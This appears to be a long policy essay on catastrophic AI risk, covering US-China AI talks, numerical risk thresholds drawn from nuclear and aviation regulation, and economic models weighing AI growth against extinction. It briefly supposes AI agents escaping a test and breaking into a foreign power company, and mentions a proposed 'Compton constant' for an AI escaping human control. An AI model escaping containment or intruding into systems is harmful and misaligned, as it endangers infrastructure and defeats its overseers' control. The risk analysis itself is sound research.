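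Hendrycks and colleagues reply to these objections that states will probably spy on and sabotage a frightening project whether or not anybody approves, so it is better for them to do it under rules that everyone understands. This is a strong argument for the rules, but it doesn't show that the result will be stable. The threat of sabotage may fade as one country pulls ahead, because the best AI will also help its owner find spies and repair software. Rivals who expect this have another reason to act early.

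### Wars that start over something else

A quarrel that has little to do with AI could also draw the leading powers into war. In the "60-Second War", a scenario by Martin, the United States and China are in a tense dispute over Taiwan and are racing to build human-level AI. They develop lethal bioweapons, drone swarms and new kinds of nuclear weapons. China then invades Taiwan, and the war that follows is worse than a nuclear war fought with today's weapons.

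Martin considers war the biggest threat among the kinds of misuse he studied, because there are clear ways it could cause massive destruction. He rates its severity as high and its plausibility as moderate. The 2019 survey behind his study gives these ratings little support, because the responding researchers' median confidence in their own estimates was only 2 out of 7.

In his scenario, AI makes the war more likely even if neither state can safely strike first. It raises the stakes, because both governments think the winner of the race will dominate the future. Automated command systems could also misread a situation and respond before anyone has time to correct them.

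Smaller conflicts might start such a war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not between great powers are likely to increase the risk of great-power war and catastrophic terrorism. They think any effect on the risk of losing control over AI is still speculative.

Their model of direct escalation multiplies the rate of smaller conflicts by the chance that great powers join on opposing sides, the chance that the conflict then escalates, and the chance that efforts to calm it fail. They count 61 conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most since the data began in 1946. Suppose that in any year each has a 10% chance of drawing in opposing great powers and then a 5% chance of escalating, and that diplomacy fails 5% of the time:

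61 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.015, or about 1.5% a year

These probabilities are invented, and probably too high, since no proxy war led to open war between the superpowers during the Cold War. But they show how much the yearly risk depends on the last step, diplomacy. If AI raised the failure rate of diplomacy from 5% to 10%, diplomats would still succeed nine times out of ten, but the yearly risk would double.

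Kempkey and colleagues give reasons to expect diplomacy to get harder. Cold War leaders often had hours to decide, and a patron could restrain its allies or deny responsibility for what they did. Faster autonomous weapons would leave less time for this, and fake videos could make it hard to know what had happened. Small wars also let great powers test AI weapons, and these tests can speed up the arms race between them. But AI might also improve crisis management and help people verify what is true.

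The study is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. It doesn't estimate the risk of great-power war, and its conclusions assume that smaller states and armed groups get access to capable AI. It is a good reason not to plan only for a direct clash between Washington and Beijing. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan alone could kill more than 2 billion people, according to Xia and colleagues, and each of those countries now has the backing of a great power.

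### What the United States and China have agreed

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the dialogue is about the risks and benefits of AI and that the next exchange is due by November.

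The announcement left out most of the details the channel would need to work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the channel had no starting date and that the governments had not defined which incidents count or what information they would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. He expects one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country without permission.

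A channel for reporting AI incidents could help prevent retaliation after an accident. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and got into a Chinese power company, Beijing might reasonably think it was under attack, and a quick, believable warning could stop it from retaliating. But the channel is only for incidents, so a government could deliberately build a decisive weapon without having anything to report through it.

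In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This is much less than inspecting each other's data centres, but comparing tests might make it easier for officials to agree on what makes a model dangerous.

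Six days later the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump announced that the countries would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ, in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

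Bessent described a more specific agreement. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the leaders agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person being involved. This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It could help prevent automated systems from starting a war by mistake, but it would not prevent a safe first strike, because in Bostrom's scenario a human leader gives the order.

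Trump and Xi also met Russian President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that the three declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks. The article also quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins SI wins."

If both governments believe that, the chip restrictions carry a risk. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, says in the VOA article that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. A country that believes this can wait. Restrictions that work well enough to end the belief would strengthen the American lead, but they would also make waiting look more dangerous to Beijing.

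### Who could accept this risk?

The leading state has the most to gain and is the most likely to accept the risk. Its government can argue that somebody will get the weapon first and that a rival would use it worse, which may be true. But AI companies make the same argument about their competitors, and it gives the rival an equally good reason to race. It also justifies keeping up much better than it justifies seeking a monopoly, because a country can protect itself from domination without being able to dominate everyone else.

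The leading state's citizens might be safer from foreign attack, but they would also live near the targets of any retaliation. In a democracy they can vote against the policy, though this is difficult if the weapons programme is secret. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with a strategic monopoly could use AI surveillance to make a totalitarian government almost impossible to remove, so citizens would have to trust every future government as well as the present one.

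Rivals have little reason to accept another country's monopoly. They might accept a balance in which each side can check on the other and stop a project that goes too far, even if neither trusts the other. This is the best argument for MAIM, since a race to dominance offers them only the hope of winning. Still, they would be accepting MAIM because the alternatives are worse, and each year under the threat of sabotage is another chance for someone to misread an attack.

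Almost four in five people live outside the United States and China. Most of their governments have no nuclear weapons, no leading AI company and no seat at the bilateral talks. These people could benefit from cheaper medicine or an ally's protection, but a large nuclear war could starve them. If the two countries agree on guardrails, other governments could ask to see the rules and have independent inspectors check that they are followed. The September announcement did not offer them access to the rules or independent inspections.

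## Numerical limits on acceptable risk

The United States and China have announced "joint guardrails" for AI without specifying how much risk may remain. They could specify this with a *risk threshold*, the highest probability of a particular harm that a government or company will tolerate, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations have used limits like this for decades. Scientists have faced much greater dangers without an agreed limit, and they made opposite decisions in 1945 and 2024.

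### "Three in a million"

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a few colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could set the air on fire. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that made others fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the concern. Meanwhile Hans Bethe studied the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015) gives the transcript of a 1991 interview in which Bethe described the episode.

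Emil Konopinski and others at Los Alamos later did a much fuller calculation. They concluded that burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could replace it, so the fire would die out. Shortly before Trinity, the first bomb test, on 16 July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) reports that General Groves, who ran the project, was annoyed at first but later decided that the joke had calmed people's nerves.

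People still repeat the story that the scientists went ahead because the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. The number comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. Buck wrote that Compton told her he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was "slightly less".

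Unlike the calculation, the number is not well documented. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing resembling a probability of catastrophe in Konopinski's report. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was simply impossible. In 2000 he told Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent still thinks Compton probably gave the figure, because Compton never corrected the article. That is weak evidence, since people leave many errors uncorrected and Compton died three years later. At best, the number is a journalist's report of one man's private limit, published 14 years after the test.

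Later writers have also changed the figure. Horgan and *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) both give it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The latter, a blog post, describes a proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark and three students that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. They named it after a calculation that no one has shown to have produced a number.

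The physicists had good reasons for their confidence, and they were right. But Konopinski's report mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way and recommended further work. According to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", which still leaves some chance of it. Nobody estimated the chance that the analysis had missed something.

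If Compton did use his limit, it allowed a fairly small number of expected deaths. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945:

0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 = 6,900

The war had killed tens of millions. But the calculation leaves out everyone who would never have been born, and almost none of the people at risk knew that a decision was being made. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* explains that Compton and Oppenheimer continued because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

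### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked in the journal *Science* that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. Such bacteria would be built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, and some of the scientists had been working towards creating them. They did not propose an acceptable probability of disaster.

One reason was that the harm could be worldwide and permanent. Immune systems might not recognise the bacteria, natural predators might not eat them, and nobody could remove them once they had spread. The scientists did not trust safety features built into the bacteria to prevent such harm.

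The other reason was that the benefit was small. Mirror-image molecules might make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already make many of them without a living mirror cell. A mirror bacterium would mostly be a cheaper way to produce them. Lower manufacturing costs can hardly justify even a tiny risk of a disaster that kills most of the world's plants and animals, so it matters little that nobody can estimate the risk.

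In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss the problem, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium, but the recommendation doesn't bind any government. Researchers also disagree about which steps towards a mirror cell should be allowed. For example, a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would be useful by itself but also a large step towards a complete mirror cell.

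Refusing mirror bacteria was fairly easy, because no company was selling them and nobody would be able to make them for at least another decade. A government that forbids an AI model that could help with a weapon gives up much more, because the model also writes software and answers medical questions. A government that wants to keep those uses has to accept some risk and decide how much.

### How other industries set limits

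Airlines and nuclear operators can't reduce risk to zero either, so their regulators set a maximum. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur at most once in a billion flight-hours (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). If airliners fly 100 million hours a year, that limit allows about one such failure every ten years.

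Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, give the American limits for nuclear power. Operators have to show that the chance of damage to the reactor core is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and that the chance of a large radioactive release is below 1 in a million. France's limit for reactor failure is ten times stricter. Even a strict limit per reactor allows accidents when there are many reactors. The world has about 440, and if each ran exactly at the American limit for core damage, the expected number of accidents would be:

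440 × 0.0001 = 0.044 a year, or one every 23 years

Britain uses two limits for the risk a nuclear plant poses to a member of the public. An annual chance of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or *ALARP*, which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost a "grossly disproportionate" amount.

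Under ALARP, an AI company would have to work out what each safeguard costs per death it prevents. If a filter cost $30 million a year and prevented 10 expected deaths, the company would pay $3 million per death prevented, well below the $12 million implied by Righetti's figures for bioterrorism. It would have to install the filter even if its model was already under the upper limit. If the same filter cost $6 billion a year, the company could probably refuse. Critics complain that the rule is vague and can hold back innovation, but it gives companies a reason to keep improving safeguards after they have met the minimum.

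Like expected harm, a limit on each person's risk can't distinguish between many small accidents and one enormous one. Many regulators therefore set separate limits for events that kill several people at once, and some make these limits much stricter as the death toll rises. Koessler and colleagues give the Dutch rule for nuclear power, which allows:

- an accident that kills 10 people once in 100,000 years
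- an accident that kills 100 people once in 10 million years
- an accident that kills 1,000 people once in a billion years

Each time the death toll grows tenfold, the allowed probability falls a hundredfold, so expected deaths fall tenfold. Anyone who thinks society recovers more easily from ten small disasters than from one large one has a reason to want this kind of rule.

Limits on acceptable risk differ greatly between industries and countries. For events that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million, a British figure for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, a Swiss figure for tunnels and fixed installations. A government that wanted to apply an industrial standard to AI could therefore choose almost any figure in that range.

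The stricter rules also stop making sense at the death tolls a superweapon might cause. The Dutch formula, if extended to epidemics that kill 2 million people, would allow one about every 4 quadrillion years. Several natural epidemics have each killed more than 2 million people in the last 120 years. The Dutch regulators never meant their rule for such events, and an AI developer could not show that it complied.

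### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose a way for AI developers to use such limits without having to calculate the risk of every release from scratch. It has three steps:

1. State a harm and the highest probability of it that is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the route from what an AI system can do, through what an attacker would do with it, to the harm.
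3. Use the model to find the ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

That ability becomes the capability threshold. Staff can then test a new AI system for it, which is much easier than estimating how many people the system might kill.

As an invented example, a government decides that AI may increase the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 100,000 people by at most 1 in 10,000. Its analysts think that ten groups a year try to carry out such an attack, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI:

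10 × 0.00001 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 a year

An AI model that doubled each group's chance would add another 1 in 10,000, exactly the government's limit, so the capability threshold is a doubling. A model that tripled their chance would add 2 in 10,000, twice the limit.

A company could still release a model that tripled the chance of success if its safeguards were good enough. If they stopped three quarters of the groups from getting any help, the added risk would be:

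0.0002 × 0.25 = 0.00005, or 0.5 in 10,000

Risk thresholds have an advantage over thresholds like Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, which describe what a model can do but not how much danger the company would accept. A company can also set risk thresholds for every danger in deaths or dollars, which lets it check that it isn't strict about biology and careless about hacking.

Koessler and colleagues don't think the numbers are reliable enough to be the only basis for a decision. They want risk thresholds to inform decisions alongside other considerations. If a model exceeded one, for instance, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests.

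### Total risk, added risk and five companies

In the example, the limit applies to *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds. If it applied to the total risk, the existing danger of 1 in 10,000 would already reach the limit, and the government would have to forbid every model that made an attack even slightly easier. Marginal risk is the more practical basis for a company's decisions because the company can't control the rest, although the victims of an attack have no reason to care which part of the risk came from AI.

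The limit on marginal risk should be an absolute number, because the same percentage increase can mean very different amounts of harm. Koessler and colleagues point out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

Choosing the baseline is harder. If five companies have equally dangerous models, the first release adds nearly all the risk, and the other four add very little to what attackers can already do. If each company includes its competitors' expected models in the baseline, even the first company to release can claim that its model adds no risk.

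Safeguards don't solve this if attackers can try several models. Say that all five companies release a model that triples the chance of success, and that each company's safeguards stop three quarters of the groups. Each company on its own adds 0.5 in 10,000, half the limit. But if a group tries all five models and the safeguards fail independently, its chance of getting help from at least one is:

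1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76

The industry as a whole then adds about 1.5 in 10,000, which exceeds the limit even though every company has obeyed it. In reality the safeguards probably share some weaknesses, so a trick that fails on one model may fail on the others too, and the combined risk would be a little lower.

A regulator could avoid this by setting one limit for the whole industry. American rocket regulators did something similar when they replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast with a combined limit of 100 in a million. An industry limit for AI would be harder to divide among developers. A sixth company would need part of the allowance that the first five already had, and a foreign developer of open-weight models could use up the whole allowance without permission.

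### What companies and lawmakers call a catastrophe

Companies and governments have named many of the harms they want to prevent, but they have rarely set a maximum acceptable probability for them. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI both describe such harms in their safety frameworks. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to publish their plans for dealing with "catastrophic risk". The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 forbade the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Later amendments brought the act, which takes effect in January 2027, closer to California's law. Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

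| | Harm | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (2025) | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | None stated |
| OpenAI (2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None stated |
| California | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | None stated; the risk must be "foreseeable and material" |
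| New York, as first passed | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | None stated; the risk must not be "unreasonable" |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure; companies define their own levels of risk | Left to the company |

The harms differ so much because the definitions have different purposes. Fifty deaths is a sensible threshold for requiring reports and published plans, since a government would want to hear about an attack long before it threatened civilization. But the same probability limit can't be right for both 50 deaths and Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion, which is 24 million times as many. Nuclear regulators set separate limits for accidents of different sizes, and AI regulators could do the same.

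xAI's framework of August 2025 did include a numerical target, which was that its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. This limits how often a safeguard fails, not how often people die. Somebody who kept trying would also have a good chance of getting an answer eventually.

Stelling and colleagues gave each of the twelve companies they assessed a score below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The companies often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" in their frameworks without saying how to measure them. A company that states no limit still accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, but outsiders can't tell what that level is or notice if it rises.

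### Unreliable estimates and the pressure to estimate low

The capability threshold in the worked example depends heavily on the existing risk of an attack. If that risk were 0.3% a year, the biosecurity specialists' estimate for human-caused epidemics, a model that doubled it would add 30 in 10,000, thirty times the limit. To stay within the limit, the threshold would have to fall from a doubling of the risk to a rise of about 3%. With the 0.1% baseline that Righetti used for lone attackers, the threshold would be a 10% rise. No laboratory trial could measure such small effects. The trial with 153 beginners was too small to detect even a doubling reliably.

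Aviation and nuclear regulators have much better evidence than anyone has for superweapons. Engineers can test an aircraft part thousands of times, and airlines record small faults long before anybody dies. Their limits also mostly concern accidents. The one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft failures does not cover hijackings. A superweapon attack is much more like a hijacking than an engine failure, because attackers look for the weakest point and change their plans when they find it guarded.

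Some of the missing information is split between companies and governments. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about terrorists and weaknesses in their own defences. A joint estimate could therefore be better than either side's, though still rough.

In 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts how far they agreed with statements about such limits, on a scale from −2 to 2 (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Most agreed that there were no reliable methods for estimating the risks (average 1.23). They were evenly divided on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically bar a model from release (0.00), but they wanted the thresholds to inform the decision (1.22). This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend, though the support isn't fully independent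 because Jonas Schuett worked on both studies. The survey also had no question that directly addressed whether thresholds were a good idea.

The experts worried even more that companies would play down risks to stay below the thresholds (1.44). A limit set in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But, like the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped, it also gives the company a reason to find less risk, and the company may not have to lie to do so. If an estimate multiplies five steps, from planning an attack to carrying it out, and the company's staff are a little hopeful and put each step a fifth too low, the result is only a third of what it should be:

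0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate different steps, so that nobody can easily aim at a convenient total. Regulators could also check the company's work or make their own estimate. These measures would help with deliberate distortion but would do little about a mistake that everyone in the field shares.

The safety review of a collider at Brookhaven, New York, illustrates the problem with not setting a limit beforehand. Around 2000, some people feared that the new collider might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn the Earth into matter like itself. The review used the Moon's long survival to calculate upper bounds on this risk. Its first version said that even a bound of 1 in 10,000 over the collider's ten years left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this remark, the reviewers withdrew it and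 said that they had never needed the bounds because the theoretical case for safety was strong enough. By then, as Kent understands it, the American government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original version.

Kent calculates that even the reviewers' later and most cautious upper bound on the risk, about 1 in 100,000, allowed for up to 60,000 expected deaths, though the real risk may have been zero. He argues that, to be consistent with the rules on radiation, the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone should be below about 1 in a quadrillion per year, even if future generations count for nothing. Few people could prove that an activity was that safe. Kent also recommends that experts with no stake in a project debate the limit before anyone calculates the risk. This is easier to follow, and it would have caught the mistake at Brookhaven.

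### When the calculation itself is wrong

A very low estimate can be less reassuring than it looks, because the argument behind it may contain a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, expresses this in a formula. If X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A company might calculate a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is seriously wrong, and in that case the real risk is 1 in 1,000, the total is:

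0.0000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000011

The risk is about eleven times the company's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the estimate a thousand times smaller would hardly change the total.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg apply this to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. They assume, generously, that only 1 in 10,000 safety arguments as good as the collider's has a serious flaw. If the collider's argument is flawed, they think it would be overly bold, without further argument, to put the chance of disaster below 0.15%. Together, those figures give a risk of about 1 in 7 million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ for the same collider. A number that small can't be a realistic measure of anyone's confidence, because it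 leaves no room for ordinary human error.

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and the collider has run for years without causing a disaster. But experts do make serious mistakes. In 1954 the American test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons, two and a half times the prediction. Its designers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had also produced the calculation about the atmosphere, had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill, and one man died.

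AI companies understand their models much less well than physicists understood the air, so their arguments need a larger allowance for error. Independent checks can reduce that allowance, especially if the checkers use a different method. But no calculation is likely to show that the chance of a terrorist causing the worst outcome with next year's model is as low as one in a billion. If that outcome is so bad that only a probability that low would be acceptable, the developer has to rule it out some other way or give up the project, as the biologists decided to do with mirror bacteria.

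### Who may set a limit for everyone

Behrens and Özcan find that government agencies usually decide how much risk is acceptable in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. Companies then have to prove that their products are safe enough, and inspectors check. AI companies mostly set their own limits and judge whether they have met them. Regulation in other industries often came only after an accident. The United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam collapsed. Waiting for a disaster before regulating would be much riskier with superweapons.

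The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey strongly opposed letting companies set the thresholds alone (−1.43), even temporarily (−1.03). They were less opposed to governments setting them alone (−0.42), but preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). Respondents from private companies were less supportive than the others of deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08, compared with 0.70), a step that Koessler and colleagues' proposal depends on.

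Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limits, because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when other people bear the risk. The argument is good within one country. American voters can remove a government that accepts too much danger, and American courts can review what its agencies do. People in Nigeria or Indonesia share the risk but can do neither.

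A panel doesn't automatically solve this. Of the survey's respondents who gave their location, 61% lived in the United States, Britain or France, which have about 6% of the world's people. The experts also supported input from AI companies (1.12) more than input from the general public (0.66). Some feared that most people lack the technical knowledge to contribute.

Estimating the chance that a model will help someone make a virus takes technical knowledge, but people need much less of it to say what chance they would accept, if somebody explains the figures honestly. American nuclear regulators have consulted the public on their safety goals. Each government could hold a similar consultation on AI and bring the result to international talks. The countries where the leading companies are based could then agree not to allow more risk than the others had accepted. They have little incentive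 to do so at present, because the stricter limit would bind their own companies first.

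## Trading growth and longer lives against catastrophe

A fixed limit on risk can allow the same danger for a technology that cures cancer as for one that makes batteries slightly cheaper. Most people would accept more danger for the cancer cure, and economists have tried to work out how much more. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones uses a simple model in which AI makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. With one change, his model also covers a weapon that kills only part of humanity.

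### Jones's model

Society chooses how many years to run a powerful AI technology. Each year makes people richer and carries the same small chance of ending the world. The model uses these symbols:

- **T** is the number of years society runs the AI.
- **c** is what an average person consumes in a year, and **c₀** is today's level.
- **g** is yearly growth while the AI runs. Jones uses 10%, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years.
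- **δ** is the yearly chance that the AI kills everyone. Jones tries 1% and 2%, and says he made both figures up.
- **u(c)** is *utility*, meaning how good a year of life is for someone who consumes c. Being dead counts as zero.
- **γ** measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

After T years, consumption is c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). The utility function is:

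u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

The constant ū makes life better than death, and Jones chooses it to match how Americans value their lives today. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six years of consumption. Jones calls this ratio v(c), and it rises as people get richer.

Another year of AI gives people g in extra consumption, but costs them a chance δ of losing a life worth v(c). They should therefore stop when:

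v(c) = g / δ

If g is 10% and δ is 1%, they should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If δ is 2%, the threshold falls to five years. A year of life is already worth more than that, so in this case they should never start the AI.

### Why the value of extra money decides the answer

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Counting today's American average as c = 1, utility is then:

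u(c) = 7 − 1/c

On a scale where life today is worth 6, no amount of money can make it worth more than 7. Getting richer can therefore add at most 1, while dying in a catastrophe would lose all 6.

How long society should run the AI depends heavily on γ. With a 1% yearly risk and γ = 1, it should run the AI for 40 years. People would become 55 times richer if they survived, but there would be a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. With γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. With γ = 3, the total risk is only 2%.

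Jones finds γ = 1 unappealing because it implies that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. He notes that many economists use values above 1.

### Longer lives

In Jones's second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it switches on the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting, depending on whether AI brings fast growth or infinite consumption and whether it also halves the death rate.

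| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ = 2, halving the death rate is worth far more than infinite wealth. Extra years hold their value better than extra money, which soon stops making life much better. A lower death rate also directly offsets the risk of catastrophe, because both change a person's chance of being alive next year.

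The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mostly on medicine. It makes the very optimistic assumption that AI would halve the death rate, which in this model raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. An AI that only made people richer would justify a much smaller risk.

### What to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

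Jones's main example has a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Even with such weak safeguards, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce.

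One danger Jones considers is a superweapon. He imagines that "bad actors" could use a data centre full of brilliant AI biochemists to invent a virus ten times deadlier than smallpox. In slides from August 2025, he suggests that nuclear weapons have been manageable because they are so rare.

Current estimates of the risk from bioterrorism are much lower than the risks in his examples. Righetti's estimate of 10,000 expected deaths a year would come to about 0.001% of humanity over a decade. A risk of that size would justify cheap measures such as screening DNA orders, but not spending 8% of GDP.

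### A weapon that kills a tenth of humanity

In Jones's first paper, an event that kills 10% of people is as bad as a 10% chance of extinction, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He admits that many people would disagree, but the assumption makes his model easy to adapt to a weapon that leaves survivors.

*Illustration, using Jones's second model with an invented weapon.* With γ = 2, the total value of the future is:

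7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g)

Here m is each person's yearly chance of death, and 0.01 reflects how much less the future counts than the present. Without AI, m is 1% and growth is 2%:

7 / 0.02 − 1 / 0.04 = 325

Now suppose AI raises growth to 10% but creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 800 million people, a tenth of humanity. This adds 0.1 percentage points to everybody's yearly chance of death:

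7 / 0.021 − 1 / 0.121 ≈ 325

The benefits and the danger cancel out. If each attack killed everyone, the break-even chance would be ten times lower, at 0.1% a year.

The calculation assumes that the attacks never stop, but survivors might give up the technology after the first one. If they keep the wealth they have gained, return to 2% growth and face no more attacks, the break-even chance rises from 1% to about 1.5% a year. But if attackers have already downloaded the model, survivors who give up the technology lose the extra growth and still face attacks.

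A 1% yearly chance of 800 million deaths means 8 million expected deaths a year, 800 times Righetti's figure for bioterrorism. By this measure, AI could be worth the risk from lone attackers even if its benefits were much smaller than Jones assumes. The result is less comforting for war between great powers, because if a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, AI would have to add only about a 1 in 600 yearly chance of one to reach the same 8 million expected deaths.

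The illustration also wrongly assumes that the survivors can carry on as before. The attack would kill nurses, farmers and engineers, and many more people might die as hospitals and food supplies failed. *Welfare costs of catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) includes both deaths and economic losses, and finds that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of annual consumption, partly because a pandemic might also cause an economic collapse.

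### The deaths caused by delay

People also die when society turns down a dangerous technology that could have saved them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and counts only the interests of people alive now.

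His simplest calculation gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would mean about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

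Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while researchers make AI safer. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work saves more lives than the delay loses. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and more than nine years when it starts at 50%. The results can be very sensitive to the assumptions. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, people should launch immediately if they value all future years equally, but never if they discount the future by 3% a year.

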